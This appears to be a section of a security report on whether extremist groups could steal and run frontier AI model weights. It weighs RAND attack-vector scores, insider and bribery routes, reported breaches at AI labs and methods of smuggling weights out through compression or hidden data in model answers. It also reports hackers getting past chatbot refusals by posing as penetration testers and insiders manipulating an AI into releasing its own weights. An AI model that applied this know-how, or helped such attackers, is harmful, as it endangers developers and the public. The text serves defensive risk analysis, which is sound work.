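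Aum also reportedly stole technical data from companies, and software firms tied to it reportedly did work for Japanese government agencies. These reports are less certain than the history of Aum's weapons, which rests on interviews with the people who made them. If the reports are right, the software work is more worrying for a technology company than the thefts, because clients willingly give contractors access. It would still be weak evidence that Aum could have found and copied a closely guarded file. Writing ordinary software takes different skills from defeating a customer's security, and Aum badly misjudged its members' abilities in other projects.

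### The hacking record of other extremists

The case of Ardit Ferizi resembles the anthrax episode. Ferizi, a hacker who sympathised with the Islamic State, stole personal data on American personnel in 2015 and passed it to the group. The Islamic State benefited from his skills without having to train or employ him. However, a list of names is much easier to steal and use than model weights, because it takes up little space and can frighten people as soon as someone posts it.

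*Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026) draws on monitoring of extremist channels by Moonshot, an organisation that tracks violent extremism online. Extremists mainly use AI for translation and propaganda and, more recently, for planning attacks. In June 2025 the Islamic State's branch in Khorasan, a region centred on Afghanistan, described AI as a morally neutral tool and advised supporters on which products to use. Other Islamic State supporters have asked one another for help with "dark" language models, which criminals offer for purposes that ordinary chatbots refuse. People with the skills to break into a frontier laboratory would not usually need such help. Neves concludes that extremists remain well behind cybercriminals in how skilfully and how widely they use AI.

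The important exception is the Com, a loose online network that includes both cybercriminals and people devoted to violence and abuse. One of its groups, 764, specialises in coercing victims with sexual images (sextortion). Neves reports that members of Scattered Spider and LAPSUS$, two of the most successful cybercrime groups, also belong to nihilistic violent extremist groups. Cases linked to the Com have harmed or killed at least 5,040 people and organisations over the past five years, by a count that Neves considers too low. The count combines arson, murder, extortion and child abuse, so it reflects the network's scale more than its hacking skill.

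Public accounts seldom give the size or cost of a team, so any placement of these groups on RAND's scale is a rough judgement.

| Group or person | Resources | Known computer work | Rough place on RAND's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Thousands of followers, at least $300 million, about five years | Reported thefts of company data and reported software contracts | Money above OC4; hacking skill unproven |
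| Ardit Ferizi | One capable hacker | Theft of data on US personnel | About OC2 |
| Islamic State supporters online | Volunteers, mostly looking for advice | Guidance on encryption and AI tools | About OC1 |
| Extremists who also belong to leading cybercrime groups | Experienced criminal colleagues | Cybercrime, mostly for money | Possibly OC3 |

This record contains no OC3 cyber operation by an organisation that wanted mass death. Aum could have paid for one many times over, but RAND's label describes what such a group could afford, not what any has done. The people in the last row come closest on skill, since RAND puts famous criminal hacking groups in the same category. Neves doesn't say how many people are involved in both criminal hacking and the violent subculture, and sharing that subculture is far from wanting everyone dead. Still, one or two of them would be enough to give a more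 destructive group the experience it lacked.

### Buying the missing skills

A group with money but no hackers can try to hire some. Criminals known as access brokers break into organisations and sell that access to others, who may use it to steal data or demand a ransom. Other criminals sell attack software or carry out intrusions for a fee. Because of this market, often called crime-as-a-service, the buyer of an attack no longer needs to understand every step of it.

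Neves describes several recent products sold by criminals. In March 2026 a seller on a hacking forum advertised an AI system that phones people, talks to them and ranks them by how likely they are to fall for a scam. Storm-2139, a criminal group, used exposed login details to bypass the restrictions on Microsoft's hosted OpenAI models, then sold access with instructions. The only evidence for some of these products is the seller's own description, and criminals have reason to exaggerate. Storm-2139's customers could use the models but never held the weights, which stayed on Microsoft's machines.

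The market for network access is least helpful for what an omnicidal group would want most, a way into the part of an AI laboratory that holds the weights. Brokers make money from ordinary companies with ordinary weaknesses. Access to the weights would be rare and extremely valuable, and whoever had it could offer it to a government or use it to extort the laboratory. An extremist group would have to offer more than the seller could get elsewhere, or be the only buyer the seller knew. It would also have to trust a stranger who might be a fraud or a police officer. Criminals who steal for money may refuse to help a group they know wants to kill everybody, although a sensible buyer would hide that aim.

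Shared beliefs would weaken these obstacles. Neves found that people active in both cybercrime and violent extremism were building AI-assisted tools and promoting them in extremist channels, sometimes for free. The sellers of one product promised that it would find and publish a target's private details "in seconds". Tools for harassing individuals are far from what a thief would need to copy terabytes out of a defended network. More importantly, the sellers and buyers already belong to the same circles, so a buyer could find a technically able partner without going to an anonymous market.

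### Borrowing skill from AI

AI could supply some of the labour that a small group can't recruit. In a case that came to light in February 2026, a few hackers with no state backing used Claude and ChatGPT to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records. According to Neves, they got past the models' refusals by claiming to be penetration testers, professionals whom organisations pay to attack their own systems. The models found weaknesses, identified important targets and built some of the tools. Researchers judged the hackers relatively unskilled, though they knew something about security. The case shows that a small group with frontier models can do serious damage to an institution, but how far this applies to a frontier laboratory depends on how well the Mexican agencies had protected their records.

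The trend figures in the same article need more caution. CrowdStrike, a security company, counted 89% more attacks by adversaries using AI in 2025 than in 2024, but some of that growth probably comes from attackers who would have struck anyway and have started using AI. Flashpoint, another security company, found a 1,500% rise in online discussion of malicious uses of AI between November and December 2025, but a one-month rise in discussion is poor evidence about the number of successful attacks.

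Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate the effect more systematically. They built models of nine kinds of attack, including ransomware by OC3 attackers, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. For each kind, they broke the risk into four factors:

**Expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success**

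The researchers first estimated each factor for attackers who made little or no use of AI, drawing on threat reports, past cases and an expert's review. To estimate the chance of success, they split the attack into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve security problems of a given difficulty, as measured by two sets of test problems, Cybench and BountyBench. Finally, they used a computer to draw random values repeatedly from the estimated ranges, which produced a range of possible totals.

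The factors multiply, as in the formula for harm from stolen models. Hypothetical increases of 20% in attackers, 30% in attempts, 25% in the chance of success and 10% in damage would more than double the expected damage.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time raised the estimated risk, and systems able to solve every problem in the two test sets would raise it much further. The increases came from all four factors and were larger for getting into a system, running malicious code and causing the final damage than for the other stages. Murray and colleagues found that AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. This conflicts with Neves's statement that criminals with modest resources have benefited most. The disagreement matters because most extremists are weak attackers, and AI that mainly helped professionals would leave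 them as far behind as before.

The study can't settle that question. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine attacks. Language models simulating experts produced the estimates for the other eight, and one human expert checked these for implausible values. On the attack that both groups assessed, the simulated experts roughly matched the humans on probabilities but often predicted much smaller increases in the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. The humans also disagreed widely about those quantities, and disagreed more as the test problems got harder. Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on their exact figures. They also measured harm as economic damage, which suits ransomware much better than the theft of a model by people who want to kill.

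Separating the four factors is still useful for thinking about extremists. Few groups want mass death, so making hacking easier with AI can't add many such attackers, at least in the short run, but it could raise the chance that one of them succeeds. Aum had money and patience but very few trusted workers. For a group like that, AI would fill the most obvious gap by providing technical labour without recruitment. It would help less with bad judgement. Murai ignored Takizawa's correct prediction that the truck would burn, and a leader like that may well ignore good advice from an AI too.

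### Secrecy, informers and distrust

A group planning an atrocity has to hide it from the police and from most of its own members, which quickly gets harder as more people take part. If each participant had an independent 1% chance per year of talking to the authorities (an illustrative figure), a team of ten would have about a 10% chance of exposure in a year, and a team of 100 about a 63% chance. An operation that takes months is therefore much riskier for a large group than for a small one. Hired specialists add to the risk because they have no loyalty to the cause.

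Aum used violence against people who might expose it. In February 1989 its leaders strangled Taguchi Shuji, a follower who wanted to leave and knew about a death that the cult had covered up. In December 1994 members used the nerve agent VX to kill a man they suspected of informing the police. One participant testified at trial that Aum's leader, Asahara, always assigned several people to a crime and that they watched one another. Danzig and colleagues think that shared guilt drew the cult's leaders closer together. When Nakagawa became depressed after taking part in the murder of the Sakamoto family, Asahara had him locked in a tiny cell for a month with videos of Asahara's sermons playing day and night. Nakagawa later said that this had built his trust in Asahara.

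Terror kept most secrets inside the cult, but it did not improve the work. People who fear punishment are slow to report that a programme is failing. A group run this way would have the same problem if it tried to break into an AI laboratory, because its members would need to admit mistakes quickly, before defenders found the traces.

Police pressure disrupted Aum's weapons work more than the police seem to have realised. In October 1990, officers arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, not knowing that the cult was building a chemical plant on the land. Fearing a raid, Aum tore the plant down and removed every trace of its chemical and biological work. The arrested leaders spent about 50 days in custody, and the lawsuits that followed took time from people who would otherwise have been making weapons. In 1993, neighbours' complaints about a smell brought the police to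 a building where members were spraying anthrax, and the cult had to move the operation to the countryside.

The last case shows that pressure can also bring an attack forward, even when it badly disrupts a group's programme. On 1 January 1995 newspapers reported traces of sarin near Aum's main compound. The cult spent the next two months destroying its stocks, including about 20 litres of sarin, and hiding equipment. When it learned in March that the police were about to raid its buildings, it hastily made a new batch about half as potent as the one it had used in Matsumoto, and attacked the subway two days before the planned raid. Danzig and colleagues think the attack would have been considerably deadlier if the cult had kept its purer sarin.

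Outsiders would have found Aum very hard to assess while it was active. Danzig and colleagues point out that an observer who knew only of the search for uranium would have thought the cult bizarre and basically harmless, whereas one who knew only of the chemical work would have seen a capable organisation close to industrial production. A foolish plan in one part of a group is therefore poor evidence of incompetence in another, and an agency watching a similar group today could misjudge it in either direction.

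## Ways into an AI laboratory, from outside and inside

A group with money, skills and secrecy still needs a way to reach the weights. RAND's 2024 study lists 38 attack vectors, or kinds of step an attacker can take, in nine categories. For the vast majority, RAND found real attacks in which the vector had worked. It included the rest because several experts vouched for cases that had never become public, or because most of the experts who commented on a new kind of attack thought it likely to appear.

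RAND then scored each class of attacker's chance of succeeding with each vector. A score of 1 means up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. The table below lists every score for OC3, the class that includes well-resourced terrorist organisations, and the highest score in each category for OC2, a lone professional with a few weeks and $10,000.

| Category | Vectors and their OC3 scores | Highest OC2 score |
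|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Flaws that an available update would fix 4; a newly discovered flaw 4; reported flaws without a full fix 3; a large supply of undiscovered flaws 2 | 4 |
| Using existing credentials | Social engineering 5; widening access already gained 5; exposed credentials 4; cracking passwords 3 | 4 |
| Undermining the access control system | Encryption or login flaws 2; flaws in its code 2; secret material behind a protocol 2; deliberate backdoors 1 | 1 |
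| Going around the main security system | Wrong settings 3; less secure copies 3; less secure ways to log in 2 | 2 |
| AI-specific vectors | Flaws in machine-learning software 4; tampering with that software's supply chain 4; prompts that cause code to run 4; model distillation 2; model extraction 1 | 3 |
| Hard-to-reach data or networks | Networks cut off from the internet 2; eavesdropping 2; signals that leak from machines 1 | 1 |
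| Physical access | Planted portable devices 4; sensitive systems 3; devices in other places 3; evading entry controls 1; penetrating protected hardware 1; armed break-in 1; military takeover 1 | 2 |
| Supply chain | Services and equipment 4; outside code and infrastructure 4; vendors that hold information 2 | 2 |
| Human intelligence | Bribes and cooperation 4; extortion 4; access the organisation approves 2; placing a candidate 1; leverage over the organisation 1 | 1 |

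OC3 attackers score 4 or 5 on 13 of the 38 vectors. OC2 attackers do so only on social engineering (deceiving people into granting access) and attacks on software that the target has failed to update. Bribery and extortion show the largest increases from OC2 to OC3, each rising from 1 to 4, and no other vector rises by more than two points. An extremist group that grows from one competent hacker into a funded team therefore gains most in its ability to bribe and extort people.

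Nine vectors score 1 for OC3 in the table, although RAND's text counts eight. RAND calls these "likely infeasible" for attackers of that class or below, but that label is stronger than the score, which covers any chance of success up to 20%. An attack that works one time in six is a serious danger if it gives the attacker a frontier model.

An armed break-in is one of the nine, and an apocalyptic group may be more willing to attempt it than the other attackers in its class. RAND's experts had to consider whether an attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the costs and risks. Few criminals would storm a guarded building to steal model weights, but people who expect to die anyway might. The score could therefore be about right on such a group's ability but too low on its willingness. A developer that meets SL2 keeps its weights on servers in guarded data centres, so raiders would have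 to find the right machines and copy terabytes of data before the police arrived.

### How the experts arrived at the scores

RAND asked the experts it interviewed for estimates, showed them tentative scores, collected their objections and held workshops where they could debate. Most commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors. RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of opinion, since some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. It overruled experts only when the evidence contradicted them, for example when someone called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

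The experts agreed more about weaker attackers (OC1 to OC3) than about states, which helps when studying extremists. They also agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking. Their answers varied widely on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, so the scores of 4 for bribery and extortion are less reliable than the 5 for social engineering. However, they broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

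The scores are only a limited guide to the risk at a frontier laboratory. The experts assumed that the target was an average technology company at SL1, with only widely available protections. RAND considers SL1 too weak to reliably stop any but the most trivial attackers. If an attack was aimed at a particular defence, such as protected hardware, the experts assumed that the target had it. They counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if many steps remained. So the 5 for social engineering does not mean that a criminal gang has an 80% chance of stealing a model by deceiving an employee.

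Each score also describes the most capable actor in the class for that vector. In OC3, a criminal hacking group might set the score for newly discovered flaws, and a senior researcher might set the score for planting a device inside the building. A terrorist organisation with the same budget could be less capable than either of them in these areas.

These judgements date from 2024, and RAND marked seven vectors as likely to change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five in the AI-specific category. It also warned that its scores might understate the threat overall, because attackers keep inventing methods and many attacks never become public. That warning applies mostly to states, but methods that only states have today can become cheaper.

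### An example of a chain

A real theft would combine several vectors. RAND does not multiply its scores together, so the following chain is only an illustration of how they might combine. Suppose an operation needs to deceive an employee, widen the access this gives it, and then find a copy of the weights that is less secure than the main one. OC3 scores 5, 5 and 3 on these steps. If they were independent, the chance of completing all three would be the product of the three chances:

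**OC3, low end: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 ≈ 26%**

**OC3, high end: 1 × 1 × 0.6 = 60%**

OC2 scores 4, 3 and 2 on the same steps, which gives about 5% to 19%.

The steps are unlikely to be independent, because a team that is good at one is probably good at the others. In the extreme case, where any team that can manage the hardest step can manage them all, the overall chance equals that of the hardest step, which is 40–60% for OC3 and 20–40% for OC2. In defining success, RAND also told its experts to consider whether the attacker could carry out any other attacks needed first. The score for widening access therefore already includes some of the difficulty of getting in, so multiplying the scores counts that difficulty twice and makes the overall chance too low.

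Other errors make the product too high. A laboratory that notices the first step can repair the weakness and watch for the second. Each score also describes the best actor for that vector, so a chain can combine the skills of people who would never work together, such as a professional gang and a disgruntled researcher.

The SL1 target probably matters more than any of this. According to the unconfirmed account in Daily Sabah, OpenAI and Anthropic are close to SL3. If stronger defences halved the chance of success at each step, the range for OC3 would fall from 26–60% to about 3–8%. A laboratory could close this route altogether by eliminating its less secure copies of the weights. But an attacker can try more than one route, which raises the overall chance of success.

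In this example, OC3 does three to five times as well as OC2. This comparison is more trustworthy than either range because most of the errors affect both classes. Better defences would probably widen the gap, since they tend to stop the weaker attacker first.

### Believers, bribed employees and planted recruits

RAND gives no separate score to an employee who steals out of conviction. Insiders can use attack vectors from many of its nine categories, and the nearest single entry is "bribes and cooperation". A believer already on the staff would be the hardest insider for a laboratory to notice, because they have passed the hiring process, may know where the weights are, and have an ordinary reason to use the systems that hold them. They may also have no contact with any group, and there is no payment to trace.

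A group can't arrange to have such a person, though, and is unlikely to get one by chance. Suppose that one person in ten million would seriously try to kill everyone (an invented figure), and that 1,000 people at a laboratory can reach the weights. The chance that at least one of them would try is about one in 10,000. If such people were a hundred times as common among the staff as in the general population, the chance would still be only about 1%. These estimates cover only people who want everyone dead, and many more people might help a group whose aims were vaguer or better hidden. An employee can also adopt a group's beliefs after being hired.

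An employee with extremist beliefs might not need to steal the weights. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that researchers often test "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the guardrails of the public version. An employee with access to one could ask it for help at work and leave with the answers. They wouldn't have to copy a huge file or find machines to run it on, but every question would pass through systems the employer can monitor. Transformer also raises the possibility that a malicious insider could manipulate an AI system inside the company into handing over its own weights.

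Bribery and extortion let a group take the initiative, and anyone with useful access is a possible target, but every approach reveals something. Suppose each person approached has a 10% chance of agreeing, a 30% chance of telling the employer and a 60% chance of refusing quietly. If the group keeps asking until someone either agrees or reports it, it gets its insider only a quarter of the time. A careful group would choose its targets better, but it would usually have to hide what it wanted the model for, as it would when hiring criminals.

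Extortion is one of the few methods of attack that violent extremists have already used, notably the sextortion group 764. Most of the group's known victims are easier targets than a senior engineer who can turn to a company legal department for help. A frightened employee is also unreliable and may do as little as possible or go to the police once the demands grow.

A recent case shows what a well-connected outsider might offer an employee. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, over an audio recorder hidden in an executive conference room. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken conversations, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*,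 a Reuters report, says that the recorder was inside some toilet paper and that Alfozan often communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a new AI company in Saudi Arabia. A court filing alleges that he used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to the country. Prosecutors also allege that a Saudi military official bought the tickets on which Alfozan's wife and infant son left the United States, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026).

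These allegations are untested, and they concern conversations rather than weights. If true, they show how much an insider can do with a simple device and a building pass. They are less informative about extremists, because few violent groups can offer a job at a new AI company or a comfortable life in another country. Such groups would have to offer an insider cash, a cause or relief from a threat.

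Placing a recruit inside the laboratory is the slowest route. RAND scores it 1 for OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, so it considers this largely a method for states. A group would need a member whom a frontier laboratory wanted to hire, and who would stay loyal for as long as it took to get the job and earn access to the weights. Aum had followers with good degrees and reportedly got software firms into government work, but most groups have far fewer people to choose from. A state can train several candidates and wait years for one to succeed.

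The distinction between a planted recruit and a believer is not always clear. Someone who reads a group's material online, decides on their own to help, and applies for a job belongs to no organisation that could have placed them. They would still face the same competition for the job, but the group would need no resources. A vendor may also employ contractors whom the laboratory never interviewed. How much one person can do alone matters most for all these routes, and that depends on the laboratory's vetting and internal controls.

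### Getting the weights second-hand

An extremist group could also buy or download a model that someone else has stolen. People who might leak a model out of greed, anger or a belief that software should be free surely far outnumber those who want humanity to end. RAND's scores for criminals and disgruntled employees therefore matter even if no extremist attempts a theft.

There seems to be no well-documented case of a criminal selling stolen frontier weights, so any account of such a market is guesswork. Clearly, though, the seller would keep a perfect copy. A government or a rival company might pay a great deal to be the first or only buyer, but the seller could then offer the same file to others for less, and so could every buyer. An extremist group with a modest budget is thus more likely to be a late customer than the first one, and by then the model may no longer be at the frontier.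 The group might also be cheated, because a buyer without much expertise could struggle to tell a stolen frontier model from a free one under a new name.

Posting the weights online is simpler than selling them secretly, and worse for everyone else. An extremist group can then get them without money, contact with a seller or hacking skill, and police have no transaction to watch. The one advantage over a secret sale is that the developer and the authorities soon learn what has leaked. They can't retrieve it, but they can start preparing for its misuse.

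RAND's two examples of irreversible leaks are both of this kind. The weights of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, appeared online in March 2023, when Meta had been giving them to approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed the leak of a model with performance close to GPT-4's and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither public account involves a break-in at the developer.

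Both leaks show how quickly a developer loses control once other people hold copies. They are poor evidence of how hard it is to steal a model that has never left the developer's systems. A company that lets customers run a closed model on their own machines takes on some of the same risk, because its weights are only as safe as the least careful customer keeps them.

### Leaks, thefts and break-ins on the public record

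The *International AI Safety Report* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is consistent with the LLaMA and Mistral leaks if they count as unauthorised publication by people who already had the weights, rather than theft. In the autumn of 2026 the Reuters journalist Alper wrote, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that few cases were known of hostile actors stealing weights, but the article identifies none.

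The thefts that have reached court involve documents. Fortune (2024) reported that in March 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, with four counts of stealing trade secrets while secretly working with two companies based in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. According to The Indian Express, he had taken thousands of pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology. An insider can remove that much text far more easily than terabytes of weights. The case shows that a laboratory can unknowingly employ a thief, but it is weak evidence of whether he could have taken a model.

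Outsiders have broken into frontier developers too. In 2023 someone hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack messaging channels open to the whole company. In July 2026 three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security firm, used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. The firm says the researchers then got into some internal systems, including the shared repository that holds most of OpenAI's code. OpenAI says this repository does not contain model weights.

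In October 2026 a startup called Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's human researchers tried for a few days and failed, and that its AI agents then got in through third-party business software in less than 12 hours. Cathedral reached meeting transcripts, Slack messages and salary information, but not source code or model weights. Anthropic described the access as limited and said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day.

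The comparison between Cathedral's people and its agents is striking because both attacked the same target, but it is a single case described by a company that sells cyber operations, and the agents may have benefited from what the humans had learned. Both break-ins suggest that a small team with good AI tools can now do work that required a larger team than that, as RAND assumed in its 2024 scale, and that the outer parts of a laboratory are much easier to reach than the weights. The intruders were security companies that reported what they had found, so we don't know how far they would have got if they had been trying to steal a model and had kept going.

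The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is probably the most relevant incident for a group that wants a dangerous model. Anthropic had released the model only to selected testers because it considered the model capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. Members of a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement and supported their account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by SiliconANGLE (2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model using information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup, according to Fortune (2026).

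The group reportedly used the model regularly for purposes other than hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a vendor's systems. It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Nobody is reported to have copied the weights, so Anthropic could still cut the group off, and any monitoring and refusal training remained in place. Still, a handful of people with no known state backing used one contractor and some leaked information to reach a model that its developer thought too dangerous for general release.

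RAND scores vendors with access to information at only 2 for OC3 and 1 for OC2. The Mythos case and Cathedral's entry through another company's product make those scores look low, but one or two successes can't show that they are wrong, because nobody publishes the number of failed attempts. RAND was also scoring steps towards stealing weights, whereas the forum members seem to have wanted only to use the model.

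Outsiders can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training a new model on the existing model's answers. In September 2026, US agencies said that six AI firms based in China had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The firms obtained the models' outputs, not their weights, and had to train their own models. Few extremist groups could do this at that scale, but such groups could download a resulting model if one of the firms published it.

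None of the reported incidents involves a group that wants mass death. This is only mild evidence that such theft is rare, because the public record is incomplete. According to RAND, most advanced intrusions last for years before discovery, and national security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states. People who plan to use a stolen model for killing also have a strong reason to stay silent, unlike criminals who want a ransom and must eventually contact their victim.

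At the end of September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who represents Silicon Valley, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Alper reports that Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their models' weights, and on the measures the companies use to prevent it. The letter was mostly about competition with China, but Khanna also warned that the theft of an advanced model by a hostile non-state actor could endanger all of humanity. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

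## Copying the weights out and running the stolen model

An intruder who reaches a frontier model's weights still has to get them out, and the file is enormous. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) and the developer stores each in two bytes. The file is then 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the speed of the connection determines how long it takes to send:

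**At 1 gigabit per second: 16 trillion ÷ 1 billion = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours**

**At 1 megabit per second: 16 trillion ÷ 1 million = 16 million seconds, or about 185 days**

A theft that takes one night on the fast connection takes half a year on the slow one.

### Capping outbound data

A developer can use this by limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The limit still helps after an intruder has beaten most other defences, because it gives the defenders more time to notice the theft. If they have a 1% chance of noticing it each day (an invented figure), a thief who needs 185 days has about a 16% chance of finishing first, compared with about 99% for a thief who needs one night.

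Anthropic introduced limits on how fast data can leave its systems in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the limits as preliminary, experimental and more unusual than the other measures, many of which follow established practice. The company hopes to lower the limits until even a thief who had compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before being detected. The announcement gives no figure for the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

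Anthropic designed these protections to stop terrorist organisations and criminal hackers, among others. It excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, as well as employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. The protections are therefore not designed to stop an extremist sympathiser who has such a job. Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. In 2024, RAND recommended physical limits on bandwidth as one of several measures against the strongest attackers. These measures might take around five years to put in place. An intruder can't raise a physical limit by taking over the software.

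The limit can't be lower than the traffic that customers need. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. At that rate, a connection of 1 megabit per second could serve about 360,000 users. But the paper also assumes that a model like GPT-4 has 100 million daily users, and a service that size would send out about 3 terabytes of text a day, more than the whole file in the example above. The developer would have to limit each group of machines separately, and a thief who controlled many groups could take a different piece of the model from each.

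The thief might also hide pieces of the weights inside the model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for this. A separate, trusted machine recalculates what the model should have written and flags answers that differ too much. Unaltered answers also vary slightly between machines, which leaves some room for hidden data. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check reduced what a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic, with a false-positive rate below 1%. The researchers estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model this way would take more than 200 days instead of about one day. They tested only models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, so the check is unproven on models close to 1 terabyte in size.

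Rinberg and colleagues point out that a very slow theft may be pointless, because the model could be out of date before the thief has copied all of it. This is more reassuring about commercial thieves than about extremists, because an old model can still do everything it could when it was new. However, its advantage over models that anyone can download will have shrunk.

Developers could tighten the limit on outgoing data further by shrinking the legitimate traffic. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reduced a model's answers to about 3% of their original size by asking the model to restate them briefly and then compressing the text. If every answer shrank that much, a limit of 1 megabit per second could fall to 30 kilobits per second, and copying the weights out would take nearly 17 years instead of 185 days.

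In a more extreme experiment, a small model attempts a problem, asks a large model ten yes-or-no questions, and revises its answer, so only ten bits have to leave the machines that hold the large model. This fixed 23–72% of the problems that the small model had got wrong and a larger one had got right on easier tests, and 7–38% on harder ones. However, on several tests the small model did about as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain came from giving it more time to think. Customers who pay for the large model would probably notice the difference in quality.

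### Compressing the stolen weights

Thieves can use compression too. Developers compress models to run them cheaply, so the compressed version has to work well and quickly. A thief only needs a file small enough to send, and can repair the damage afterwards with some further training. Brown and colleagues tested how far weights could be compressed under these looser requirements, and achieved sixteenfold compression with little loss of quality. In the trillion-parameter example, that cuts the transfer time at 1 megabit per second from 185 days to about 12. With a 1% daily chance of detection, the thief's chance of finishing before being detected rises from 16% to 89%.

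The evidence for sixteenfold compression comes from a very small model. Brown and colleagues compressed two Qwen2 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and ran them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. The compression ratios below are relative to storing each model at two bytes per parameter.

| Model | Compression | MMLU score after repair |
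|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | None | 56.5 |
| | About 8 times | 55.5 |
| | About 14 times | 54.9 |
| | About 28 times | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | None | 70.5 |
| | About 5 times | 65.5 |
| | About 7 times | 61.2 |
| | About 11 times | 48.5 |

The third row best supports the headline, with a ratio closer to 14 than to 16. The larger model lost far more, but it received only a twentieth as much repair training, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models compress badly. Brown and colleagues suspect the opposite. They found that the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model stayed close to the originals even at a ratio of 160, but they did not fully test whether the compressed model still worked. A model could also keep most of its MMLU score while getting much worse at the long technical tasks a dangerous group would most want help with.

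Brown and colleagues also calculated how compression would affect a theft from a public chat service. In their scenario, the intruder already controls the server and hides the weights in answers sent to accounts the intruder operates:

**Days needed = compressed size of the weights ÷ (output per account per day × number of accounts × share of the output that can hide data)**

**Chance of success = (1 − daily chance of detection) ^ days needed**

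One estimate is for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, leaked through up to 200,000 accounts, with up to a tenth of the output available for hiding data. At those upper limits, a text-only service would leak the uncompressed model in 6,000 days, or a copy compressed to 1/32 of its size in 188 days. If each user also received one image a day, those times would fall to 118 days and less than four days. Images and sound contain far more data than text, so offering them makes a service much harder to protect against this kind of leak.

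Few extremist groups could operate 200,000 accounts, and with 2,000 accounts each of these times would be a hundred times longer. The scenario also assumes a 0.1% daily chance of detection, however fast the thief works. A 32-fold ratio is higher than any in the table. Compression makes theft easier, but the more dramatic estimates depend on generous assumptions about the attacker.

The same study tested three defences. Training the weights to be harder to compress made the compressed file only 3–10% larger, which would add at most about a day to the 12-day theft. The second defence repeatedly changes the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could easily undo this for a single layer, although recovering the whole model seemed much harder. They preferred the third defence, a hidden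 watermark that records when and where a copy was in use. The watermark could help investigators after a theft, though it can't prevent one.

### Machines, software and staff

A group that has stolen the whole file needs hardware to run the model. Developers often run models at one byte per parameter instead of two, which halves the memory needed. A model with a trillion parameters then takes up 1 terabyte of memory on accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes, has about 1.1 terabytes, just enough for the model and a modest amount of working data. At two bytes per parameter, the group would need two such servers.

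Nebius, which rents out chips, charges $5.40 an hour for an H200 and $8.50 for the newer B200 from October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026) lists July prices for complete servers from two larger providers. The purchase prices, from guides collected by IntuitionLabs (2026), are rougher.

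| Eight-chip server | Price | Cost of 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| H200, rented from Nebius | $43 an hour | $31,000 |
| H200, rented from Amazon | $48 an hour | $34,000 |
| H200, rented from CoreWeave | $50 an hour | $36,000 |
| B200, rented from Nebius | $68 an hour | $49,000 |
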